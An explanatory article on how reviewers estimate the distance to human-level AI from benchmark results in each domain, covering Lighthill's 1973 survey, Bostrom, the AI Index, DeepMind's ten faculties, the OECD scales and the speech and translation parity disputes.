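# Judging the distance to human-level AI from the state of the art in each domain

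## What a review across AI subfields tries to find out

Artificial intelligence (AI) has subfields such as computer vision, language processing, game playing, planning and robotics, each with its own problems and researchers. A review across subfields collects the best results from each and compares them with what people can do. Reviewers do this for various reasons, but most readers want to know how far AI is from human level.

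No single result shows how close AI is to human level, because machines beat people at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy. According to the *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, several leading models now meet or exceed human scores on PhD-level science questions and competition mathematics. Yet models that win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad read an analogue clock correctly only 50.1% of the time, according to Stark Insider's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index* (2026), a news summary of the survey. Either result alone could give a misleading picture of overall progress, so reviewers assess each domain separately. A domain is an area of ability, such as perception or language, whether or not one subfield covers it.

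### The inference in five steps

A reviewer estimates the distance to human-level AI in five steps. The reviewer lists the abilities that matter, sets a human standard for each, finds out what the best systems can do, measures how fast they are improving, and uses the remaining gap and the rate of improvement to estimate the distance. Suppose, for example, that human-level AI meant only being able to copy out handwritten letters and pack parcels.

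That list is a substantial claim, since a machine could do everything on it and still be unable to hold a conversation. In real reviews the target is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across the range of cognitive abilities. Definitions differ on how wide that range is and which people count, so a claim about AGI should include its definition.

The reviewer needs a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare systems. Suppose the letter benchmark measures the share of words copied correctly, and the parcel benchmark measures the share of orders packed without a breakage. The reviewer also needs a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. Suppose ten office clerks copy 96% of the words correctly, and ten warehouse workers pack 90% of the orders without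 a breakage. "Human-level" at letters then means matching those clerks on those letters, and the phrase means very little unless the reviewer states the group and the tasks.

A review next tries to establish the state of the art, the best result that any system has achieved on a stated task by a stated date. Suppose it is 94% for letters and 40% for parcels this January. These scores measure a model together with its harness, the software that gives the model its prompts, tools and memory during a test. If the letter-reading model gets 94% with a tool that enlarges faint words and 89% without it, both scores are accurate, but a reviewer who compares last year's score without the tool to this year's score with it will mistake the tool's effect for an improvement in the model.

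Under the same conditions a year earlier, the best scores were 92% and 30%. If H is the human baseline, S the best score and r the yearly gain, the simplest estimate of the years remaining is (H − S) / r.

| Domain | Human baseline | Best score now | A year ago | Yearly gain | Gap | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying letters | 96% | 94% | 92% | 2 points | 2 points | 1 |
| Packing parcels | 90% | 40% | 30% | 10 points | 50 points | 5 |

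The definition asked for both abilities, so the slower domain decides the answer: five years.

That number changes easily with the assumptions. If trained archivists who copy 99% of the words replace the clerks as the comparison, the wait for letters grows from one year to two and a half. Averaging the two domains instead of waiting for the slower one cuts five years to three. The assumption of a straight line matters even more, because the two past scores are also compatible with progress that slows down or speeds up. If the yearly gain in packing halves each year (5 points, then 2.5, and so on), the score never gets past 50% and the machines never catch up with the warehouse staff. If the gain doubles each year (20 points, then 40), they overtake the staff before the second year is out.

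Benchmarks also become less informative near the top of the scale. Some words may be so badly smudged that people can't agree on them, and then no system will score much above 98%. A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates systems. After that, scores stay flat whether or not the systems are still improving. Stanford HAI reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a single year, which leaves almost no room to measure the next year's progress.

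### Lighthill's survey of 1973

Such reviews began well before most of today's benchmarks existed. In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council, which was receiving a growing number of applications for AI grants, asked the Cambridge applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The Council published his survey with several replies, all available as Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), *Lighthill Report*.

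Lighthill sorted AI work into three categories by its long-term purpose. Category A, "advanced automation", aimed to replace people at specific jobs such as recognising characters, translating languages or proving theorems. Category C used computers to model the central nervous system, so it belonged with psychology and neurobiology. Category B, which was meant to bridge the two, consisted of building robots that mimicked human functions such as hand-eye co-ordination or conversation within a very small world, like a chessboard or a table top with coloured blocks. Lighthill also counted programs with no body as robots.

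He found respectable but disappointing progress in automation. Programs did well when their designers had built in detailed knowledge of one problem, as with DENDRAL, which inferred chemical structures from mass-spectrometer data. Speech recognition worked only with tiny vocabularies, and handwriting recognition seemed "completely out of reach". He often compared AI with ordinary engineering. An automatic landing system built with classical control methods already outperformed human pilots, and AI had nothing comparable. Models of the nervous system had mostly helped psychologists by showing that some theories could not be made to work. He was much harsher about robots, and wrote that a general-purpose program that could solve problems across a wide field seemed "as remote as ever".

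Lighthill blamed the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possible combinations as a problem gets bigger. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) gives the example of a program looking for a five-line proof, with five axioms and one rule of inference. It can try all 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences. For a fifty-line proof there are 5⁵⁰, or about 8.9 × 10³⁴, which is more than any computer could try. Success in a small world may therefore be very weak evidence of success in a larger one. Lighthill made the same point to colleagues who were encouraged by Terry Winograd's program for conversing in English about blocks on a table. He replied that a large computer with very sophisticated programming had been only just enough for slow conversation about a table top.

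Lighthill gave no date of his own for human-level AI. Some scientists had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He contrasted their views with the general conclusion of people who had studied the programs, which was that highly general systems with large stores of knowledge were unrealistic in the twentieth century. He declined to speculate beyond that century. He did predict that AI would break up as a field over the next twenty-five years, with engineers taking over the work on automation and biologists the work on brain models.

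The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied that Lighthill had misdescribed the middle category, B. He thought B stood for basic research, with its own clear aim of finding out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour. If he was right, it was a mistake to judge B by what it contributed to the other two categories. The survey also may not have been fully independent. *Brain boxes* (2025), a Royal Society blog article drawing on work by the historian Jon Agar, notes that Lighthill was given quite a strong steer about the expected findings. A note in the archived copy of the report describes the consequence, a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and their funders that lasted almost a decade.

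Chess gives some idea of how well the survey has aged. In 1972 the best programs played like a county club player, and masters beat them easily. Twenty-five years later IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Anyone who had expected the slow progress of the previous twenty-five years to continue would have been badly wrong. Lighthill's claim that programs succeeded through specialised knowledge and raw speed held up better, since Deep Blue was a special-purpose program.

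### Bostrom's survey of 2014

Bostrom writes that it was once reasonable to suppose a chess program would need abstract concepts, flexible plans and perhaps a model of its opponent's thinking to play at grandmaster level. A special-purpose algorithm on a fast processor turned out to be enough. A program's high score can therefore be weaker evidence of general ability than a person's, because a person who plays chess that well can also do many other things.

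The "State of the art" section of Bostrom's first chapter includes a table of twelve games. He rates programs as superhuman in eight of them, although in one, a naval war game, only when the program worked with a human partner. Bridge programs were as good as the best players. Outside games, he lists speech recognition good enough to draft parts of the book, imperfect but usable translation, and routine machine reading of handwritten addresses, which Lighthill had thought out of reach. Bostrom concludes that essentially every system in use was narrow, and he derives no date from the list. He takes dates instead from surveys of experts, which defined human-level machine intelligence as the ability to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Their combined median gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2040. He thought the surveys put too little probability on later dates.

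In one row of the table, however, Bostrom does make the whole inference. Programs for the board game Go had reached the level of a very strong amateur, 6 dan, by 2012 and were improving by about 1 dan a year. At that rate, he wrote, they might beat the world champion in about a decade. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016. Go suits this method about as well as any domain could, because it is a single well-defined skill with an established human ranking and a steady trend. Even so, the estimate was more than twice as long as the actual time, because new methods made programs improve faster than the earlier rate.

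### Measuring progress continuously

A book chapter goes out of date quickly. In 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, tried to build a survey that researchers could keep adding to, an open online notebook called *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017). EFF wanted to separate hype from real progress and to learn which kinds of AI it should start dealing with on legal, political and safety grounds. The notebook had entries at three levels. A problem was an important category of task, such as answering questions about pictures. A metric was one way to measure progress on a problem, usually a test dataset, and a measurement was a particular system's score at a particular time.

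Eckersley and Nasser also tagged some problems by human difficulty. The tag "agi" meant that the most capable humans can do the task, "super" that only the very best humans or human organisations can, and "verysuper" that neither can at present. They called human performance "a very arbitrary standard", useful mainly because it is familiar. In their 2017 entries, abstract games, including Go, were largely solved at superhuman level. The Allen Institute's Aristo system scored 61.3% on elementary-school science questions without diagrams and 36.3% on those with diagrams. Writing computer programs from a description in ordinary language was "a very unsolved problem".

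One unsolved problem in the notebook is to build a single system that can solve all the notebook's solved problems. Any table of best results has a weakness here, because each row may belong to a different machine. In the invented example, the best letter-copier and the best parcel-packer could both match people in five years without any one system being able to do both jobs. EFF also pointed out at the launch that some problems were still so hard that no good datasets or benchmarks existed for them. A survey built from benchmarks will tend to miss these problems, which may well matter most for judging the distance to human level. The notebook gives no estimate of that distance, and work on it stopped after 2017.

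The AI Index, which began in the same year, is still running. Its first edition, Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017), covered activity in the field, such as conference attendance and investment, as well as technical performance. It also compared systems with people in areas such as speech recognition, question answering and computer vision. Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* presented the findings as significant improvements in the ability to mimic human performance. MIT Technology Review's *Progress in AI isn't as Impressive as You Might Think* (2017) took the same report as evidence that human-level machine intelligence was not just around the corner. Both readings could be right, because systems can make large gains on particular tests while remaining far from human-level intelligence, and the tests alone do not show how far.

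Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the ninth edition of the Index, found that by April 2026 AI capability was accelerating very unevenly. Its technical chapter records strong results in science and mathematics, but AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, still failed roughly one attempt in three. Self-driving vehicles had reached mass deployment, although robots struggled in unstructured surroundings. Researchers call this a jagged profile because AI is far above people in some domains and far below them in others. Estimating the distance to human-level AI from such a profile requires further assumptions. The economist Robin Hanson made his estimate by asking experts how far their own subfields had come, while the AGI Score adds up results across abilities to produce a single percentage.

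## Choosing which abilities to review

Both estimates depend on which abilities the reviewer counts. In the invented example of letters and parcels, a reviewer who left packing off the list would have estimated one year instead of five. A reviewer who added an ability on which machines had made no progress could not have given a date.

In principle, the definition of AGI determines which abilities to review, but early definitions suggest different lists. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can be used in almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. That suggests a list of jobs, with speed as one criterion. The definition in a 2007 book titled *Artificial General Intelligence* includes some self-understanding, self-control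 and the ability to learn to solve unfamiliar problems, which suggests a list of mental processes.

### Four ways to draw up a list

The easiest approach is to list AI's subfields, as Bostrom's survey, EFF's notebook and the AI Index all more or less do. Researchers in each subfield already maintain benchmarks and know the best scores, so the reviewer mostly has to collect them. But such a list reflects what researchers have worked on, so it includes computer vision but probably omits the ability to stay focused on a dull task.

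Another source of abilities is human intelligence testing. Psychologists who give people large batteries of mental tests find that the scores cluster into broad abilities, and the ten components of the AGI Score come from a well-known theory of those clusters. Plenty of human scores are available for these tests. But the tests were designed to measure differences between people, so they tend to leave out things nearly every adult can do, such as picking up a cup, even though some of those things are very hard for machines.

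Cognitive science offers a list of mental processes, which researchers identify through experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients. A process can be on this list even if people hardly differ in it. However, good tests for machines may not exist yet.

Economists usually prefer a list of tasks that people are paid for. The expert surveys that Bostrom used set a similar standard by asking about most human professions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) considered task lists but decided against them for two reasons, which it gives in *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*. First, a modern economy has thousands or tens of thousands of distinct tasks, too many for most readers to follow. Second, most tasks need several skills at once, and AI may affect each skill differently. Taking a patient's blood pressure, for example, needs conversation,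 careful hands and some judgement about the reading, and a machine might be good only at judging the reading. The AI company Anthropic has matched millions of conversations with its Claude models to tasks in O*NET, an American database of occupations, but the OECD notes that this covers only what people do by chat.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most detailed list based on cognitive science. It has ten faculties, each with narrower abilities.

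| Faculty | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in and processing information from the senses | Recognising objects, telling speakers apart, understanding text |
| Generation | Producing outputs | Writing, speaking, controlling a body or a computer |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters | Ignoring distractions, noticing sudden changes |
| Learning | Acquiring knowledge and skills | Learning from practice, from rewards or by watching others |
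| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time | Recalling facts and events, remembering an errand, discarding outdated information |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Deduction, generalising, finding the likeliest explanation |
| Metacognition | Knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking | Judging how likely an answer is to be right, noticing errors |
| Executive functions | Directing behaviour towards goals | Planning, suppressing a habit, switching tasks |
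| Problem solving | Finding solutions in a particular domain | Solving mathematical problems, proposing experiments |
| Social cognition | Interpreting social information and responding suitably | Working out what someone believes, cooperating, negotiating |

The first eight are basic faculties. Problem solving and social cognition are composite, because they require several of the others to work together. To solve a problem, a system has to understand it, find the relevant knowledge, break the problem into parts, make a plan and carry it out.

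The list covers what a system can do, not how it does it. For example, research on people usually separates short-term from long-term memory, but Burnell and colleagues drop the distinction because it may be specific to brains. They instead ask how much a system remembers, for how long and how accurately. A language model that kept good notes in a file could presumably pass, even if nothing in it resembled human memory.

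Tools make this rule harder to apply. If a model looks up the date of a battle online, the test measures its ability to search and is weak evidence about its memory. Burnell and colleagues would still test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose the parts and the parts may be impossible to separate. They ask that the people it is compared with get the same tools.

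They leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they want testers to measure it for every faculty. They also leave out creativity, which they doubt anyone can isolate objectively. They count some of its ingredients, such as flexible thinking, under other faculties.

To build a profile, testers would give a system many tasks for each faculty, preferably private ones that it can't have seen in training. They would give the same tasks to a large sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then work out what percentage of them the system outperforms in each faculty. If 1,000 people took the attention tasks and the system beat 620 of them, it would be at the 62nd percentile for attention. The profile would list ten percentiles, one for each faculty, with no overall score.

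Burnell and colleagues describe three hypothetical profiles:

- A system below the human median on at least one faculty has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real situations.
- A system above the median on all ten will probably do well in many real situations.
- A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. The accompanying chart uses a stricter version, in which the system beats the best score in the sample on every faculty. The authors prefer the 99th percentile in the text because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

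They also describe the system above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but the system needn't match half of the people on all ten at once. If people's ten scores were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand (0.5¹⁰) would be below the median on everything, and a system just above the median on every faculty would outperform only those people on all ten. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the real share would be larger, though almost certainly less than half. The difference is much smaller for a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty, which would outperform about 90% of people (0.99¹⁰) on all ten even if the scores were unrelated.

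The paper acknowledges that existing tests can't support a reliable profile. Useful benchmarks exist for problem solving, perception and knowledge of the world, but there are large gaps for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good benchmarks are also public, so their answers may have ended up in training data. A reviewer who used the list today would have little evidence, or only weak evidence, for four of the ten abilities.

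The choice of these ten faculties is also a hypothesis. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any of them to fail at some real tasks that most people can do. They give plausible examples, such as a system that can't plan and so struggles with long tasks, but say researchers still have to demonstrate the connection.

### Attempts to fill the gaps

DeepMind tried to get the missing tests from the public through a competition on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. The blog post *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a track for each of the four gaps and a fifth for executive functions. The prizes totalled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in every track and $25,000 for each of the four best overall. Entries closed on 16 April 2026, and the organisers promised results on 1 June.

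One winning entry in the executive-functions track was Turn Bench, a set of simple games. Its co-designer, the blogger zxsimon, describes it in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In one group of games, a player either gathers resources each turn or takes several turns to build a farm that produces them, and the goal changes partway through. In one of these games, Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, had worked for five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, then kept building. In another group, the player has to discover the strengths of creatures that battle each other. Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, found an ideal match-up on its third turn, then wasted turns rechecking worse ones until about turn 13.

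All five people who tried the battle games found them quite trivial, so the failures suggest a weakness in some models. But five testers are far too few to place a model at a human percentile. zxsimon also concedes that Turn Bench doesn't closely match real work or show that scores stay stable when the prompts change.

Researchers outside DeepMind have published other tests in the thinly covered areas. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) has 452 items across the same five faculties as the competition, and every item includes questions that test how well the model monitors itself. *AwarenessBench* (2026) checks whether a model that reaches the right answer can also identify which conditions mattered to that answer. On this view, a model that answers correctly but identifies the wrong conditions has a fault in its self-monitoring that an accuracy score would miss.

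None of these is a full profile, and no full profile with a representative human sample seems to have appeared by late November 2026. A chart in *Gubernaut* (2026) shows only how much the paper's program for regulating the simulated emotions of AI agents contributes to each of the ten faculties. The chart looks like a full profile because it has a spoke for each faculty, but *Gubernaut* warns that the spokes are not capability scores.

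### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025, give ratings for every row. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the nine scales over five years, and 25 other researchers reviewed them. Each scale runs from level 1, which covers problems that AI solved long ago, to level 5, where AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The experts used test results where available and their own judgement elsewhere.

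The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives the state of the art in November 2024.

| Scale | Level | The experts' comments |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Only just level 3, because of weak analytical reasoning and false statements |
| Social interaction | 2 | Language models remember past exchanges well but perceive little of a social situation |
| Problem solving | 2 | Planning programs are superhuman in narrow areas, and language models are too brittle |
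| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero found surprising game strategies, while language models are typically at level 2 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Models struggle to evaluate their own knowledge |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Models generalise from what they know but don't learn step by step from the world |
| Vision | 3 | Systems cope with modest changes in lighting and objects but not large ones |
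| Manipulation | 2 | Robot arms work in highly controlled settings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Robots can't reliably do multi-step tasks or work with people |

AI is rated at a level if it consistently and reliably shows most aspects of the ability described at that level. Under the stricter rule in the OECD's methodology chapter, AI at a given level can reproduce all aspects up to that level. The experts seem to have followed the looser rule, since they put language models at level 3 for language despite several missing aspects.

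The experts wrote the lower levels to describe steps that AI had already taken and the upper levels to describe what remained, so almost any rating was bound to land near the middle. Level 3 out of 5 therefore doesn't mean that AI is three-fifths of the way to human ability. The OECD acknowledges this, and also that the scales are inconsistent about the difficulty of hallucination, the tendency of language models to make up information. The knowledge scale places a solution only at level 5, while the metacognition scale puts the critical evaluation of knowledge at level 3.

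As in Eckersley and Nasser's notebook, the nine ratings also describe the field as a whole rather than any one machine. For example, AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, reached level 3 for creativity but could not hold a conversation.

The ratings are now two years old and are best read as a record of AI in November 2024. The experts considered a preview of o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, but still found language models too brittle for level 3 in problem solving. They left the agents released in 2025 for the next edition. The OECD planned its first regular update for the beginning of 2026.

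### What each list leaves out

The OECD took its scales from human psychology but chose abilities that matter at work, so its list combines two of the approaches above. The table compares the OECD's list with the other approaches on four abilities that reviewers often treat differently.

| List | Physical skill | Memory | Social ability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research subfields | Yes, as robotics | Seldom a row of its own | Seldom a row of its own | Seldom a row of its own |
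| Tests of human intelligence (AGI Score) | No | Yes | Partly, under reasoning | Yes |
| Cognitive science (DeepMind) | Partly, under generation | Yes | Yes | No, but measured alongside |
| Paid tasks | Yes, for manual work | Only within tasks | Only within tasks | Only within tasks |
| OECD scales | Yes, on two scales | Yes, with knowledge and learning | Yes | No scale of its own |

Whether to include physical skill probably makes the biggest difference. The OECD suggests that level 5 on all nine of its scales could serve as a standard for human-level general intelligence. A machine with clumsy hands could not meet that standard, but its clumsiness would not lower its AGI Score.

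The choice of list can also change the verdict on a single system. In 2024, the OECD gave OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example of an advanced language model. A reviewer working by subfield might rate it on language processing and knowledge representation, which covers how machines store and use facts. The OECD's experts put such models at level 3 on the two closest scales, so the reviewer would report level 3 for both. A reviewer with a cognitive list would add social interaction and metacognition, where the experts put these models at level 2. The average would then fall from 3 to 2.5 and the lowest rating from 3 to 2.

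A list of subfields can also lead to a harsher judgment than DeepMind's list of faculties. If the subfields include robotics, GPT-4o fails that one completely because it has no body. In DeepMind's list, motor control is one of several abilities under the faculty of generation. If the reviewer averages the task scores within each faculty, which Burnell and colleagues call the simplest method, good writing and speech could make up for much of the failure in motor control.

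### Whether human categories fit machines

A more basic objection is that a list of human abilities may be the wrong way to describe a machine. zxsimon, despite winning a prize for a cognitive test, finds it odd to credit language models with cognitive abilities, because these are skills of a mind and it is debatable whether the models have one. People and models can perform alike on a test even though they work differently.

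Burnell and colleagues accept much of this. They think some aspects of human cognition probably don't matter for machines, and that machines will probably develop abilities that aren't on the list. Some already have, such as the ability to see with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Even reading is hard to place on the list. People read with their eyes or fingertips, while language models receive text directly as numerical codes, which may be why they have had trouble with spelling. Burnell and colleagues list text separately under perception and ask that a system understand a passage at least as well as a person who reads it.

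Their main reply is that the list deals only with what a system achieves, so it doesn't require a machine to work like a brain. They also call the list a starting point and expect to add abilities later. This reply seems largely right for measuring the distance to human level. If people can do something and a machine can't, the machine falls short of human generality, whatever else it can do. The reply is weaker if the aim is to judge how useful or dangerous a machine is, since abilities that people lack could matter a great deal.

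It also leaves open whether a score means the same thing for a machine as for a person. Someone who can count the mugs in one picture can nearly always count them in a similar one. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this holds for 18 models. Five of its authors had also worked on DeepMind's list, but this time the team began with mistakes by AI models that people had shared widely on social media. They sorted a pilot set of 500 such problems and similar ones into 23 narrow abilities, then wrote families of four closely related questions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. When a model had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and all versions in a family, the average for those five fell to 85.8%.

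A faculty score based on single attempts would hide that drop. The test can't replace a broader list, though, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They were looking for weak spots, and a list of only those will make machines seem further from human level than they are.

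## Choosing the human yardstick

Every ability on a reviewer's list needs a human standard, which can be the typical score of people working alone or the combined result of several. In the invented letter-copying test, where a clerk gets 96% of the words right, suppose three clerks copy each letter separately and the reviewer accepts any word that at least two of them agree on. If their mistakes are unrelated, at least two clerks will be right on 99.5% of the words (0.96³ + 3 × 0.96² × 0.04). The best machine, at 94% and gaining two points a year, would then take almost three years to catch up instead of one. In practice the group's advantage would be smaller, because all three clerks would probably misread the same smudged words.

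### Who the people are and how they work

Most human baselines use one of four kinds of people.

| Comparison group | Example | What a machine has to do to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | A representative sample of the public | Perform like someone with no special training in the task |
| Trained workers | Professional translators | Meet the usual commercial standard |
| The best in the world | A chess champion | Perform at the limit of what any one person can do |
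| A group | Several transcribers and a checker | Match what people can do by correcting each other |

The number of people tested matters too. A system exactly as good as the median adult has a 19% chance of beating at least four out of five people picked at random, so a test on five people could make an average system look exceptional. With 1,000 people, its chance of beating at least 80% of them is close to zero.

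People tend to do better with more time, familiar tools, clear instructions and decent pay, but it can be hard to say what fair conditions would be. In December 2018, Google DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professional players of StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) reports that many observers complained that the program won because it controlled the game faster and more accurately than any human could, and he thinks they were mostly right. Speed is part of the skill if the question is who wins. But a reviewer who wants to compare strategy would have to slow the program down, and it would then do less well against people.

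### Conversational speech, 2016 to 2017

Researchers score speech recognition by word error rate. They compare a transcript with a reference transcript, count the words that are wrong, missing or added, and divide by the number of words in the reference. One standard test consists of Switchboard, in which strangers talk on the telephone about a set topic, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives chat freely.

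For years the usual figure for human error on Switchboard was about 4%. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) cites this figure and reports an error rate of 8.0% for IBM's own system. That was down from the 19.3% Cambridge University achieved in 2000, but still about twice that estimate of human error.

Microsoft researchers then found that the 4% figure went back to a "personal communication", so they measured human error themselves. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo et al., 2016) describes how they added the test recordings to a weekly batch that a commercial vendor was already transcribing for Microsoft. One person transcribed each recording and a second corrected the result. The transcribers weren't told it was a test. Their error rates were 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome. Microsoft's system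 had error rates of 5.8% and 11.0%, and the researchers claimed human parity.

IBM thought the human figure looked high, so it ran its own measurement, which Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) describe in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*. The transcription company Appen chose four native speakers of American English for the quality of their past work and taught them the conventions used in the reference transcripts. Three transcribed everything independently, taking about 12 to 14 hours per hour of speech, and the fourth checked all three versions.

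| | Switchboard error | CallHome error |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's human transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's three transcribers, before checking | 5.3% to 6.1% | 6.9% to 8.7% |
| IBM's three transcribers, after checking | 5.1% to 5.6% | 6.8% to 7.8% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Saon and colleagues took the best transcriber's error rates after checking, 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome, as the human standard and concluded that machines had not reached parity. This standard was demanding because they chose the best of three transcribers by their scores on the test itself. On Switchboard, IBM's system made fewer errors than two of the three transcribers before their work was checked, and fewer than one of them afterward. On CallHome, it made more errors than all three, both before and after checking.

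The large CallHome difference probably comes from what the transcribers could hear. Microsoft had given its transcribers the same short, separate segments that its system received. In a follow-up paper, *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, Stolcke and Droppo (2017) report that, according to the IBM team, IBM's transcribers had access to the whole conversation, which would help them with unfamiliar names and ways of speaking. Giving both sides identical segments is less fair than it sounds, because people normally rely on the wider context, which the system couldn't use anyway.

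Saon and colleagues also suspected that the Switchboard test overstated how well machines perform, because 36 of its 40 speakers appear in the training data. Stolcke and Droppo checked this by looking at the other four speakers. Their system's error rate rose from 5.9% to 7.5%, but the human rate rose by about the same amount, from 6.0% to 7.7%, even though the transcribers had not trained on any of the speakers. The four were probably just harder to understand, though four speakers is a very small sample.

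People also wrote the reference transcripts. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) makes this point about the Microsoft study and notes that conversational speech has no objectively correct version apart from human transcription. Even very careful transcribers of similar recordings disagree on 4.1% to 4.5% of the words. Some of the errors in the table are therefore disagreements between people about what someone said.

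Stolcke and Droppo accept that IBM came closer to the limits of human accuracy, but point out that more transcribers, or transcribers who could confer, would do better still. They ask how much human effort the standard should allow, and the answer depends on the claim. Microsoft's figure is a reasonable standard for the transcripts that companies ordinarily buy, and its system met it under the test's conditions. But the figure is too low to support a claim that machines understand telephone speech as well as people can.

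### News translation, 2018

Two years later another Microsoft team claimed parity with professional translators. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the quality scores of human and machine translations. This definition requires a large study, because a small one can easily miss a real difference. The team collected at least 1,827 judgements for each set of translations. Bilingual crowd workers read one sentence at a time and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the English conveyed the meaning of the Chinese.

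Microsoft's best system scored 69.0. The human score depended on which human translations the judges saw:

- Translators who worked from scratch, on instructions not to use online translation, scored 68.5.
- People who corrected the output of Google Translate scored 67.3.
- The official human translation from the previous year's competition scored 62.1.

The official translation was no better than that of the competition's winning system, from the Chinese company Sogou, which scored 62.3. By that yardstick, machines had already reached parity in 2017. Hassan and colleagues note that official translations are sometimes remarkably poor, because crowd workers often paste the text into an online translator or barely know one of the languages. They therefore commissioned better human translations, which made the comparison harder for their own system.

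*Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) re-evaluated the same human and machine translations but changed how people judged them. Professional translators compared a human and a machine version side by side. Four saw the Chinese original and chose the version that conveyed its meaning better, while four others saw only the English and chose the better text. Each judge rated 55 whole articles and 120 single sentences, and could declare a tie.

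| Question | Unit | Preferred the human version | Preferred the machine version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which conveys the meaning better? | Single sentences | 86 | 103 |
| Which conveys the meaning better? | Whole articles | 104 | 74 |
| Which is better English? | Single sentences | 106 | 66 |
| Which is better English? | Whole articles | 99 | 44 |

The first row shows no significant difference, which agrees with Microsoft's result even though the judges were now experts. In the other three rows, the judges significantly preferred the human translations. Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, so its sentences could be inconsistent with one another, which a judge who sees one sentence at a time can't notice. In a six-sentence article about an app, the human translator called it "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile"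 and "WeChat Move".

The re-evaluation also has weaknesses. It had only eight judges, and their agreement was low, ranging from 0.13 to 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Läubli and colleagues also assumed from the start that professional translators were still better, and designed their test to be more sensitive to the difference. Even so, their test is the better yardstick for a claim about professional translation, because people read news as whole articles. Microsoft's result supports the narrower claim that its system conveyed the meaning of isolated news sentences about as well as a professional did.

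### How wide the human range is

The people in these two disputes were all doing professional work, so the possible yardsticks were fairly close together. The distance from a weak performer to the best in the world is usually much greater. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, has estimated how long machines took to cross that distance in several tasks.

| Task | Reached the lower human level | Reached the upper human level | Years between |
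|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the highest human rating, 2006 | About 49 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Best player, 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | High professional, 2018 | 20 or 21 |
| Image classification | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 |

Chess has the clearest scale because players' Elo ratings predict their results. A player rated D points above an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, with a draw counting as half a point. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts beginners at about 800, average players at 1500 and professionals at 2200. A professional would therefore expect to score about 98% of the points against an average player.

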